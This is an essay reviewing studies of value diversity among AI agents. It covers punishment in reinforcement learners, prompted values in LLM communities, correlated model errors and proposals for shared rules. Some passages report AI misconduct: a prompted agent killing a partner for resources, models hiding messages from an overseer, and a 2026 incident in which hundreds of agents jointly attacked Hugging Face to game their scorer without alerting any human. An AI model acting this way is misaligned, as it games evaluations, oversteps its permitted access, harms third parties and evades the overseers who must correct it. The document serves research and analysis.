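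When punishment was beneficial, the result depended on who punished. Agents that could punish only their own partners often punished cooperators at first, which discouraged cooperation. Widespread defection then gave them plenty of practice at punishing defectors, and cooperation rose rapidly after about 350 of the 2,000 episodes. Agents that could punish only members of other pairs cooperated sooner and, in the end, more. But since they met fewer defectors, they had less chance to learn whom to punish, and they never stopped punishing some cooperators. As a result, populations in which agents punished their own partners earned more in total, despite cooperating slightly less.

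Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that the extra reward could be extrinsic, such as property seized from the offender, or intrinsic. If it is intrinsic, an agent that gets 12 for punishing a defector has a taste for justice strong enough to outweigh what it loses by punishing. All five agents had an equally strong taste for justice, so the experiment doesn't test a population with a minority of punishers.

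Their numbers do suggest how variation alone could matter. In the populations that failed, each of the five agents got 7 for justified punishment, and none found it worthwhile. If three agents instead got 11 and the other two got 1, the average would still be 7, but three agents would have a net gain of 1 each time they punished a defector. When a disposition affects behavior only above some threshold, an uneven distribution can produce punishers even if the average is below that threshold. Finding out whether three punishers could keep the other two agents cooperating would take a further experiment.

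## How do mixed values change communities of language-model agents?

Language models are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, so unlike the reinforcement learners above, they start with information about human norms. Researchers turn a model into an agent by describing a situation, asking what it will do, carrying out its answer and describing the result. Such agents can talk, promise, threaten and write rules, which the learners in HarvestPatch and Cleanup could not do. But copies of one model start with the same tendencies, so researchers who want a mixed community have to make the copies differ or combine different models.

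### Values written into a prompt

Researchers usually make copies of a model differ by describing a value in the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. Some also add sample answers for the model to imitate. Both methods are called in-context alignment, and neither changes the model itself.

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used prompts for and against each of the ten values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. The prompt against benevolence, for example, describes an agent that is indifferent to others' needs and focuses on its own advantage. To check that the prompts worked, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o fill in a questionnaire that scores each value from 1 to 6.

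| Value | No prompt | Prompt for the value | Prompt against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.48 | 5.93 | 1.21 |
| Tradition | 3.69 | 5.89 | 1.11 |
| Power | 3.19 | 5.97 | 1.11 |

The prompts clearly changed the answers, but not by equal amounts. GPT-4o already scored close to the maximum on benevolence, so a prompt for benevolence could add little, while a prompt against it reversed the model's usual position. The prompts also affected other values. Schwartz's theory predicts which values should rise or fall together, but only about half of the related values moved as predicted, which is about as many as chance would produce. An agent that differs from its neighbors in benevolence may therefore differ from them in other ways too.

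A prompted value may be too short-lived to count as a moral disposition. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts produce temporary biases rather than lasting alignment. In their simulation, an agent's value lasts because the program repeats its description in every request for a decision. The agent remembers only the last three days. A reinforcement learner, by contrast, keeps its habits when training stops.

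A prompt can also work as an instruction. If an agent reads that it should disregard others' well-being and then attacks a neighbor, it may be doing as it was told. The behavior would be stronger evidence of a disposition if it also appeared in situations unlike those in the prompt, or continued after the prompt was removed.

In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to create values in a more natural way. They started with 84 ethical dilemmas, and a person labelled each one with the values at stake. A language model then wrote stories that reflected those values, and a second model discarded the implausible ones. Each agent read its stories and described its values based on them, which the researchers compare to how people form values through experience. However, the researchers had chosen the values before the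 agent read the stories, and the result was still a description in a prompt. The stories may add detail to an agent's character, but there is no reason to think they make it more durable.

### Richer conversation and more varied rules

Huang and colleagues used these characters to compare mixed and uniform communities. All the agents were copies of Meta's Llama 3.1, in groups of 4, 10 or 30. In each uniform group, all agents held values from the same one of Schwartz's four broad categories: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Balanced groups had members from all four categories, and agents in control groups were given no values.

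For 25 rounds, the agents invited each other to private conversations about anything they liked. Each agent then proposed two rules for the community, and the agents discussed the proposals without voting. The researchers scored the groups on the depth of their conversations, the quality of their rules and their resilience to safety problems.

Balanced groups scored highest, followed by uniform groups and then control groups. The balanced groups beat all four kinds of uniform group, so their advantage can't have come from having more members with the single best set of values. This makes the comparison a good test of the effect of variation. But the paper reports only the ranking, not the scores or how much they varied between runs, so it is hard to tell how large or reliable the advantage was.

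Groups of 30 agents with diverse values discussed topics such as accountability and voting systems, while control groups with no assigned values made polite small talk. The researchers also classified the groups' proposed rules by political philosophy. Nearly 90% of the control groups' rules resembled Jean-Jacques Rousseau's ideas, stressing cooperation and consensus. In the groups with assigned values, this fell to 80.3%, and 15.7% of the rules resembled John Locke's ideas about individual rights and fair procedures. These differences might come from having values at all rather than from having different ones, since thirty agents who all valued tradition would also have had more to talk about than agents with no assigned values.

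Even the comparison with uniform groups doesn't show that diversity made the agents better off. They had no resources to gain or lose, and their rules never took effect. Balanced groups also have a built-in advantage on any measure that rewards a wide range of ideas. A community might do better with one rule against lying that everyone obeys than with sixty thoughtful rules that conflict.

According to the abstract, extreme diversity makes communities unstable, but the reported results contain no clear example of this. The most diverse groups scored highest, and the only sign of a limit is that scores rose less between moderate and full diversity than between uniformity and moderate diversity. The paper also describes a plateau beyond about 30 agents, although the largest group tested had 30.

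One result suggests that mixing values has limits. Agents preferred to talk to others with similar values, so they formed separate clusters within the same community. Agents with two compatible values, such as benevolence and universalism, helped connect these clusters, and groups of such agents proposed 20–30% more high-quality rules than groups whose members had one value each. Values shared across clusters may matter as much as differences in values.

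### When a community can die out

Zhang and colleagues gave their agents something to lose. In their simulation, CIVA, 25 copies of GPT-4o start with enough resources to live for about eight days. Each agent uses up roughly one unit a day and dies if it can't pay. To earn more, it chooses one of three factories, which can together produce at most 25 units a day. A factory with *n* workers produces a share of its maximum equal to

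1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(*n* − 6))),

and divides the output equally among them. Agents can also give each other resources, pay to create new residents, propose factory mergers and attack each other.

The agents need to cooperate to earn enough to live on. Roughly, if the factories have equal capacity and the 25 agents spread out evenly, each factory runs at about 67% and each agent earns 0.67 units, which is too little. If the agents merge the factories and all work together, they produce almost the full 25 units and earn about 1 each. But a merger requires workers to contribute money, so it is a public good.

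An agent that doesn't care about others has an incentive to attack. A successful attack kills the target and transfers its resources to the attacker, while a failed one has no direct penalty. The attacker has a 50% chance of winning if the two have equal resources and an 88% chance if it has two units more. In one run, an agent with the prompt against benevolence sent another agent a gift and discussed a merger with it, then attacked it, with the message "Sorry, it's just business."

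The main outcome is the average population over the run divided by the starting population. A community that stays at 25 scores 1, and one that shrinks steadily to nothing scores about 0.5. Communities can score above 1 by creating new residents.

Zhang and colleagues first gave every agent the same prompt. Communities quickly collapsed if all their agents rejected benevolence or security, and stayed small if all sought power or stimulation. Conformity made little difference. Tradition reduced the population, partly because traditional agents were slow to accept newcomers, but it also increased cooperation and made resources more equal.

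### Tipping points in mixed communities

The researchers then varied prevalence, the share of agents with a given value prompt, testing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The remaining agents had no value prompt. In some cases survival changed abruptly rather than in proportion to the share. According to the main text, the tipping point was near 25% for agents that reject benevolence and near 75% for agents that seek power.

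Where the tipping point lies determines whether mixing helps or harms. Suppose there are four equal communities. A healthy community scores 1, and a community at or beyond its tipping point scores 0.2. The agents with the harmful value can be spread evenly across the communities or concentrated in as few as possible. The table shows the average score of the four communities.

| Harmful agents | Tipping point | Spread evenly | Concentrated |
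|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter reject benevolence | 25% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A quarter reject benevolence | 50% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Half seek power | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Half seek power | 75% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Each row has the same agents in both arrangements, so the difference comes entirely from how they are mixed. If a small minority can ruin a community, keeping the harmful agents together is better, as with the free riders in the sorting experiments. If a community can tolerate a large minority, spreading the harmful agents out makes them harmless.

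We can't tell from the experiment which rows are right. The appendix describes abrupt changes near 50% for benevolence, not 25%, and reports that survival was already close to zero when about half the agents sought power. The tested shares were also 25 percentage points apart, and these communities had only 15 agents, with three runs at each share. If the program assigns the value to each agent independently, a prevalence of 25% can easily mean two to six agents.

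There is better evidence that mixing reduced the benefit of benevolence. Communities where every agent had the benevolence prompt scored nearly twice as high as those where 75% did. If the 75% communities scored 1 and the fully benevolent ones 1.9, three fully benevolent communities and one with no value prompts would average at least 1.4, even if the last one scored zero. Spreading the same prompts evenly across all four would give an average of only 1.

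This effect is surprisingly large. GPT-4o scored 5.48 out of 6 on benevolence without any prompt, so the agents without the prompt should have been almost as kind as the others. Perhaps the prompt made agents share more by working as an instruction, or perhaps the result was partly chance.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how many residents a community could lose and still recover. They started communities with 3 to 33 residents and looked for a high population level at which the community was stable and a lower one below which it tended to die out. The gap between the two levels is the estimate. The next table compares communities without value prompts with communities in which half the agents rejected a value.

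| Value that half the agents rejected | Residents the community could lose |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 |
| Power | 11.2 |
| Tradition | 21.4 |

Communities did badly when agents sought power but, unexpectedly, they also did badly when agents rejected it. Agents that rejected power opposed hierarchy so strongly that they had little incentive to expand, and their communities dwindled. A moderate interest in power may therefore be best, but every agent could have one, so a community doesn't necessarily need a mixture of agents that seek power and agents that reject it.

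The researchers repeated the main experiments with a Mistral model and found similar patterns, but at different levels. They warn that the thresholds depend on the model. They also designed CIVA as a stress test with scarce resources and no police, which makes benevolence more important than it might be in a richer or better-governed community.

### Identical agents can change each other's judgement

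A group of agents can behave differently from its members acting alone, even when they are all copies of the same model. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, asked six language models to rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to harm someone for a greater benefit. The models answered alone or in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups discussed each case for six rounds and tried to reach a consensus, and then each agent gave a private rating.

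Groups were more willing than single agents to accept harm in personal dilemmas, where someone harms a victim directly, for example by pushing one person to their death to save five. Across the six models, the odds of a higher acceptability rating were about 1.8 times as great in groups. All six models shifted in this direction, although GPT-4.1's shift was statistically significant only in groups of three. Groups and single agents did not differ significantly in impersonal dilemmas, where the harm is less direct, as when someone flips a switch.

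In one discussion, two agents considered a parent in wartime who must hand over one of two children for fatal experiments or lose both. The first agent rated handing over a child at 2. The next ratings were 3, 4 and 5, and by the end both agents gave it a 6. Each agent praised the other's reasoning, added another excuse for the parent and raised the rating or left it unchanged. One of them then raised its rating to 7 in private.

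The experiment shows how agreement can reinforce itself, but it doesn't prove that agents need a partner for their answers to shift. The solo agents answered once, while the groups wrote several rounds of argument. A single agent that reconsidered its own answer six times might have changed it too.

Like groups of language models, human groups become more utilitarian, meaning more willing to accept harm for a greater total benefit. A 2025 study by Marta Rokosz and colleagues attributed this to people paying more attention to consequences when they decide together. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the models shifted for other reasons, which varied by model. Some models' judgments seemed to depend less on whether an action broke moral rules, while others seemed to become more impartial between strangers and people close to them. The evidence on impartiality is unclear, because the researchers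 report an overall increase in their text, but most of their estimates for individual models are negative.

The shift complicates any comparison between mixed and uniform groups, because both have to discuss a case before a researcher can tell how they will judge it. A researcher can't predict a uniform group's judgment from one member's answer, or a mixed group's judgment from the average of its members' separate answers. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that different starting positions could weaken or strengthen the shift, and they propose adding dissenters as a possible remedy. They did not test either idea, because their groups contained only copies of one model.

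### Different models and different opponents

Researchers can also create moral diversity by combining models from different companies. These models differ even without being prompted to hold particular values, and their differences persist across conversations. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) measured such differences in nine models available by early 2025. Each model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games against one opponent. Some games had a neutral description, while others involved honoring a contract, protecting users' privacy or avoiding pollution. The table shows how often six of the models chose the cooperative option, counting partial contributions in proportion to their size.

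| Model | Neutral description | Moral description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 | 20% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3 | 0% | 8% |

All nine models cooperated more when the description made the moral stakes explicit, but the size of the increase varied widely. Paraphrasing the prompts for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 changed the rate of moral choices by an average of only 1.8 percentage points, so the behavior was not just a reaction to particular words. Changing the situation had a much larger effect. All nine models behaved less morally when a low payoff could end the game for them, and most behaved best when the other player was a business partner rather than a competitor.

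Some models' choices depended more on the opponent than others' did. Backmann and colleagues estimated how much each feature of a game helped predict a model's choices. The opponent was the most important feature for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 37% of the total importance, compared with 22% for DeepSeek-R1 and 15% for GPT-4o. For Llama 3.3 the figure was 9%, which was not clearly different from zero. Claude's moves were also the most similar to its opponent's previous ones, so it behaved somewhat like a human conditional cooperator.

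The researchers also paired four of the models in the pollution games. Claude and GPT-4o remained relatively cooperative, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, whichever opponent they faced. These results show how each model behaves in a mixed pair, but not whether mixing benefits the pair. The study's payoff score compares what an agent earned with the most it could have earned against the same move by its opponent. Two agents that exploit each other can therefore both get a perfect score, even though both would earn more by cooperating.

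The privacy game shows how mixing values could affect a group. Two companies compete for users each month, and each can respect or violate users' privacy. Suppose there are 100 potential users. If both companies respect privacy, they get 50 users each. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, a scandal reduces the total to 60, or 30 each.

In the next example, two of four companies always violate privacy. The other two either always respect it or start by respecting it and then copy their opponent's last move. Companies can pair with their own type or with the other type. The results after the first month follow.

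| Pairing | Average users per company | Users whose privacy is violated |
|---|---|---|
| Same type | 40 | 60 |
| Mixed, with companies that copy | 30 | 120 |
| Mixed, with companies that always respect privacy | 50 | 150 |

If the better companies copy their opponents, mixing them with violators lowers everyone's average payoff because they become violators too. If they always respect privacy, mixing raises the companies' average payoff, but the better companies get only 25 users each while the violators get 75. This arrangement is also the worst for the public, because violators attract the most users when they face a company that won't retaliate. A steadfast agent in a mixed population can raise the agents' total payoff while making things worse for people outside the population.

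## Is a population of identical AI agents safer than a mixed one?

How similar a population's agents are also matters to people outside it, because it affects whether the agents fail separately or together. Designers usually build multi-agent AI systems from copies of one model, as Potter, Eisape and colleagues point out in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026). Developers can test that model once and expect the results to hold for every copy. Copies can also predict each other more easily, which helps them coordinate. However, copies share the same flaws, and agents that coordinate easily may also do so in ways that violate their instructions.

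Different models can catch each other's mistakes, and one may refuse to join in when another misbehaves. But they are harder to test, since each model and each combination needs its own tests. Five models form ten pairs, and developers rarely test even one pair because they build and test AI systems in isolation, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025). Adding models also makes it more likely that one of them is dangerous, much as a larger group of powerholders is more likely to include a destructive one.

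Copies of one model don't always act alike, because they receive different information and their output is usually partly random. How safe a group is depends partly on how strongly its agents' failures are correlated, so knowing whether they are copies isn't enough.

### Five agents that each fail one time in ten

Suppose five agents do the same job and each fails 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all five fail together with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 cases. The probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the failures are perfectly correlated, either all five fail or none does, so both probabilities are 10%.

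Real agents probably fall in between. In the middle column of the table, a shared flaw makes all five agents fail 2% of the time. The rest of the time, each agent fails independently with probability 8.2%, so its overall failure rate is still 10%.

| | Independent failures | Some failures from a shared flaw | Perfectly correlated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 41% | 36% | 10% |
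| At least three fail | 0.9% | 2.5% | 10% |
| All five fail | 0.001% | 2.0% | 10% |

The first row applies when a single failure is enough to cause harm, such as one agent leaking a confidential file. Identical agents are about four times safer in this case. The second row applies when the agents decide by majority vote. The last row applies when the agents check each other's work, so that a fraudulent payment, for example, goes through only if all five miss it. Independent agents are then 10,000 times safer.

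The average number of failures is 0.5 in every column, so correlation doesn't change the average harm if each failure adds the same amount, but it does if harm grows faster than the number of failures. Suppose two failing agents do four times as much harm as one, and five do 25 times as much. The average harm is then 0.7 times the harm from a single failure when failures are independent, and 2.5 times when they are perfectly correlated.

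The middle column shows that slightly similar agents can have the disadvantages of both extremes. The shared flaw causes only a fifth of each agent's failures, but it makes all five agents 2,000 times as likely to fail together as independent agents are. The probability that at least one agent fails drops only from 41% to 36%.

All these figures are based on a 10% failure rate, but a developer with only one model to test might get its rate lower. If extra testing reduced it to 2%, five identical agents would be much safer against leaks. They would still all miss the fraudulent payment 2% of the time, compared with 0.001% for five independent agents that each fail 10% of the time. Five independent agents would each need a failure rate of only 2.1% to leak as rarely as identical agents that fail 10% of the time.

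### Why everyone may choose the same model

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argued on theoretical grounds that it can lead to worse decisions overall, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives.

A small example shows how this can happen. Two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is excellent. A program that both firms can buy ranks the excellent applicant first 80% of the time, while each firm's own assessment does so 70% of the time. When a ranking is wrong, the excellent applicant is equally likely to come second or third. The firms' own assessments are independent of each other and of the program. A coin toss decides which firm hires first, and the other then hires the highest-ranked remaining applicant on its list. The table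 shows a firm's chance of getting the excellent applicant.

| | Other firm uses its own assessment | Other firm uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own assessment | 46.6% | 42.8% |
| Firm uses the program | 52.8% | 45.0% |

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better with the program whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both use it than if neither does. When both use it, the second firm gets the program's second choice, who is the excellent applicant only 10% of the time. If the second firm assessed applicants separately, it would often catch what the first had missed. So companies may converge on one model even if they would all benefit from variety.

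### Different models, same mistakes

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected if they chose wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, against an expected 13%.

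Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, even when their companies and designs differed. One pair with no publicly known connection chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. If this pattern continues, a second model will become less useful for catching the first model's remaining errors as models become more accurate.

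These percentages describe what two models answer when both get a question wrong. The five-agent example depends on how often both get it wrong, which the percentages don't show. Other tests suggest that models also often get the same questions wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. On one of those questions, all 37 chose the same one of nine wrong answers.

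*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for newer models. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If their errors were independent, this would happen on only 0.003% of questions, even if each model were wrong half the time. A majority vote among the 15 was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, at 90.5%. If 15 voters were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

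Shared errors also weaken the case for having one model check another. Kim and colleagues had some models judge others' answers. When a judge made the same mistake as the model it was grading, it marked the wrong answer as correct. As a result, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

The researchers also simulated a job market using real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model chosen at random, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so this figure doesn't measure how often the models were wrong. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers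 tend to get several and can choose between them.

All this evidence concerns knowledge and judgment about facts or job applicants, and moral dispositions may not follow the same pattern. The language models that Backmann and colleagues tested differed widely in how often they cooperated. But all six models in Keshmirian and colleagues' experiment became more willing to accept direct harm after group discussion. Using several models might therefore protect a group from one model's selfishness but not from a tendency they all share.

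### Similar agents cooperate better, for good or ill

Potter and colleagues tested whether models that process language similarly also work together better. They gave 23 models the same texts and recorded the numbers that each model computed internally. They then scored each pair of models from 0 to 1 by how closely their numbers agreed on which texts were alike. Models from the same family tended to score higher, but the least similar pair, at 0.106, was two sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

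All 276 pairs, including each model paired with itself, played four games. In the first, one model gave a one-word hint about a secret word and its partner tried to guess the word. The second was a public goods game in which each contributed dollar returned 65 cents to each player. In the third, each model demanded part of a dollar, and both got nothing if their demands totaled more than a dollar. In the fourth, each model tried to guess two thirds of the average of their two guesses.

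More similar pairs did better in all four games. The most similar pair made an estimated 66% more correct word guesses than the least similar pair. Moving from 0 to 1 on the similarity scale was associated with about 35% more money in the public goods game and 30% more in the dollar game, but only about 5% higher scores in the number game. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for differences in model size and general ability, and for whether the two models were identical or from the same family.

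However, when two models brainstormed together and then each wrote a haiku, story or biography, more similar pairs produced fewer distinct results. Quality didn't vary systematically with similarity. Potter and colleagues doubt that these relationships hold everywhere, because some studies of people have found that diversity helps cooperation or that similarity helps originality.

The two guessing games offer no reward for exploiting a partner. They measure how well models understand each other, which is useful in any joint project, including one their developers have forbidden. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which models tried to hide messages from an overseer inside ordinary text. GPT-4 did so undetected 26% of the time, and models succeeded much more often when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Copies of one model are likely to share much of this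 knowledge. Many safety proposals rely on AI systems to oversee each other, and Hammond and colleagues want researchers to test which of these proposals would withstand collusion.

Hammond and colleagues also discuss the opposite danger, that agents with different goals will come into conflict. Suppose one agent would sell a service for anything above 4 and another would pay up to 6 for it. Both would gain from a price of 5. But if neither knows the other's limit, the seller may hold out for 7 or the buyer may offer only 3, and the deal falls through. The researchers warn that more capable AI may not solve this problem, because each side would still have an incentive to ask for more. Agents that share a goal don't have that incentive, but they can still fail to coordinate if some lack information that others have.

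### Do mixed groups stay mixed?

An initial mixture of models may not keep a group's output varied. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had groups of three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds with no set topic. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote soon stopped moving far from where it began, which the researchers call semantic collapse. Human discussions on Reddit covered a wider range of meanings than model discussions of the same topics and length.

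They then tried 13 remedies, including combining models from different families, but none reliably restored variety. Making word choice much more random increased one model's vocabulary 36-fold, but the range of meanings in its conversations shrank. Training a model to produce diverse output made separate conversations differ more, but only because each deteriorated into its own repetitive nonsense.

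Collapse also occurred when a single model continued its own text, so it doesn't require agents to influence each other. The study tested most of the remedies in only three runs per model, which could easily miss a modest benefit from mixing. It measured the range of meanings, not what the agents valued, so agents that kept returning to the same topic could still have disagreed about it.

Outside the laboratory, human users can keep giving agents new material. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) studied 30,076 regularly active agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that people configure. Over several weeks, each agent's posts became less varied and the agents became slightly more alike. A minority stayed distinctive, and their users tended to value novelty, supply varied and personal material, and revise it when the agent became repetitive.

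Communities with more of these distinctive agents also had more varied posts from everyone else. The researchers selected agents for their novelty and then asked the agents' users about it, so they can't show that the users' habits caused the novelty. The evidence about those habits comes from interviews with 11 users and a survey of 53.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be working separately jointly attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 then took part in the attack. This account comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two members of METR, an organization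 that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

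Agents built alike split almost evenly over whether to join the attack, perhaps more because of which ones were running and in contact at the right time than because of any difference in disposition. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began quickly joined it. Participation rose from about 20% once one agent had shown that an attack could work. METR does not fully account for the roughly 500 agents that stayed out, and it does not compare how readily the two models joined in its main findings.

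A few agents did act differently. One concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept its access to Hugging Face's systems but avoided damaging them. When one agent asked the group for permission to email a dataset's owner, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first complied. So copies can restrain each other, at least on details. But METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

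The agents cooperated far more readily than most people do in public goods games. METR noticed no free riding, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds but continued because the task was "impossible, peers doing it." If other agents reasoned the same way, each agent that joined made it easier for the next to join, and their failures were correlated through influence as well as shared design.

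METR's findings don't show that a more varied population would have behaved better. The agents shared a model, but they also had similar instructions, the same scorer and a way to communicate, and any of these could have led them to act together. An OpenAI researcher noted that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but METR's agreed scope did not cover how training produced the behavior. Many agents stopped at the same moment on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, so nobody knows how many would have continued.

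If the agents had varied enough that each of 1,200 independently had a 1% chance of attacking, at least one would almost certainly have attacked, but on average only 12 would have. Variety offers little protection if the first agent to attack can do most of the damage alone, but much more if the damage depends on how many agents attack. That was partly the case here, since METR thinks the agents together achieved things that even a long-running single agent probably could not have.

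The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them for the investigation, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and one did not make clear that a plainly deceptive act was deceptive. METR found no specific case of an analysis agent lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

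## How much should agents share, and what may vary?

Agents can share rules for dealing with each other and still differ in what they value. Most of the proposals below combine shared rules with varied values, but they differ on how much agents must share and why anyone should accept that requirement. We can compare them using an invented market for used bicycles, in which software agents bargain for their owners and disagree about how honest a buyer should be.

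### Three buyers with different views on honesty

Suppose every buyer can pay up to 100 and every seller would accept as little as 60. They settle halfway between the seller's minimum and the limit the buyer states. A candid agent states its true limit and pays 80. A bluffing agent treats exaggeration as a normal part of haggling, so it claims a limit of 80 and pays 70. A lying agent also makes up facts, such as a rival seller asking 65, and the real seller matches that price.

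| Buyer | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Bluffing | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| Lying | 65 | 35 | 5 |

The two sides gain 40 between them in every row, so at first dishonesty only moves money from sellers to buyers. But sellers who later find out that a rival offer never existed may refuse to deal with software agents, since they can't tell candid agents from dishonest ones. Each refusal wastes a gain of 40, and candid agents lose deals because of other agents' lies.

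### Accepting one rule for different reasons

In *The Advantages of Moral Diversity* (1992), the philosopher Amélie Rorty argued that people benefit, both practically and morally, from living among others whose values and priorities differ from their own. She accepted that unchecked diversity can lead to chaos and that general principles help prevent it. But in her view, people don't have to interpret or justify those principles the same way, as long as the principles shape habits and institutions so that people succeed in cooperating. She thought it best to leave some principles ambiguous, and to treat some moral conflicts as failures of practical cooperation rather than disagreements about which theory is true.

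Drawing on David Hume, she also described how agreement in practice might grow. People start with separate projects that the same state of affairs would satisfy. If they are lucky, they come to understand each other well enough to write rules for coordinating, and they may eventually share some goals.

An ambiguous principle would not help the bicycle market much. All three agents could accept "bargain fairly", but the lying agent could keep inventing offers and sellers would still refuse to deal. Ambiguity is safer among people whose habits are already compatible. Rorty's test distinguishes constructive opposition, which leaves everyone better off in terms of their own projects, from bullying, which frustrates one side's projects by closing off its options. By this test, bluffing seems constructive, since the seller still gains 10. The invented offer is harder to classify, because the seller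 gains 5 from the sale but might have held out for more without the lie.

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus proposed a more exact condition, that a moral rule has authority over people only if each of them has reason, by their own standards, to prefer it to having no rule on the matter. Their reasons can differ, and nobody has to think the rule is the best one. Muldoon similarly expects people with different perspectives to reach common rules by bargaining.

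The market shows how this condition narrows the options. Suppose that without a rule, sellers' distrust ruins a share f of all sales, and that either of two rules would restore trust:

- A ban on invented facts would still allow bluffing, so the lying agent would bluff and gain 30.
- A disclosure rule would make every buyer state its true limit and gain 20.

With no rule, the lying agent averages 35 × (1 − f), so it prefers the ban to no rule if f is above 1/7, and disclosure to no rule only if f is above 3/7. The bluffing agent prefers the ban to no rule whenever distrust ruins any sales, and disclosure to no rule if f is above 1/3. So if distrust ruins between 14% and 43% of sales, the ban is the only one of the two rules that every buyer prefers to no rule. The candid agent can accept the ban because it stops the worst lies, the bluffing agent because it fits its view of bargaining, and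 the lying agent because distrust would otherwise ruin too many of its sales.

If distrust ruins fewer than 14% of sales, the lying agent does better without any rule, and neither rule meets Gaus's condition. The others would then have to exclude the lying agent or put up with it. The calculation assumes that agents judge rules only by what they gain. A candid agent that thought bluffing was seriously wrong might reject a rule that allowed it, whatever the effect on sales.

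### What a shared rule has to settle

Even a rule that everyone accepts needs enforcement. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) define norms in terms of sanctions, which are words or actions that convey social approval or disapproval. A behavior is normative if people across a large group conventionally approve of it or disapprove of the alternative. By this definition, a ban on invented offers is not a norm if nobody disapproves when an agent breaks it.

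A system of shared rules has to settle which acts deserve sanctions, who applies them, and how disputes end. Different people can be responsible for each. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules but private individuals chose whether to enforce them. A system that leaves any of these three questions open risks feuds like Ann and Ben's, or violations that nobody punishes. The bicycle market could let sellers report suspicious offers, have its operator check whether the rival seller exists, and give an arbitrator the final decision on suspending an agent.

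Agents also need practice at enforcing rules, and a pointless rule may provide it. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found that reinforcement learners could enforce a useful taboo more effectively if their population also had a taboo on something harmless.

The 2020 preprint describes an experiment of this kind in detail. Eight agents at a time gathered berries of 24 colors, each worth 4 points. One color was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps later, when it cut the value of every further berry to 1. This delay made it very hard to learn which berry was responsible. Agents could also fire a beam that took 35 points from the target and 20 from the user. Köster and colleagues compared three kinds of population:

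- In the first, there were no taboos.
- In the second, an agent that ate a poisonous berry changed color in the eyes of the others, and whoever hit it with the beam received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.
- In the third, eating one kind of harmless berry had the same consequences as eating a poisonous one.

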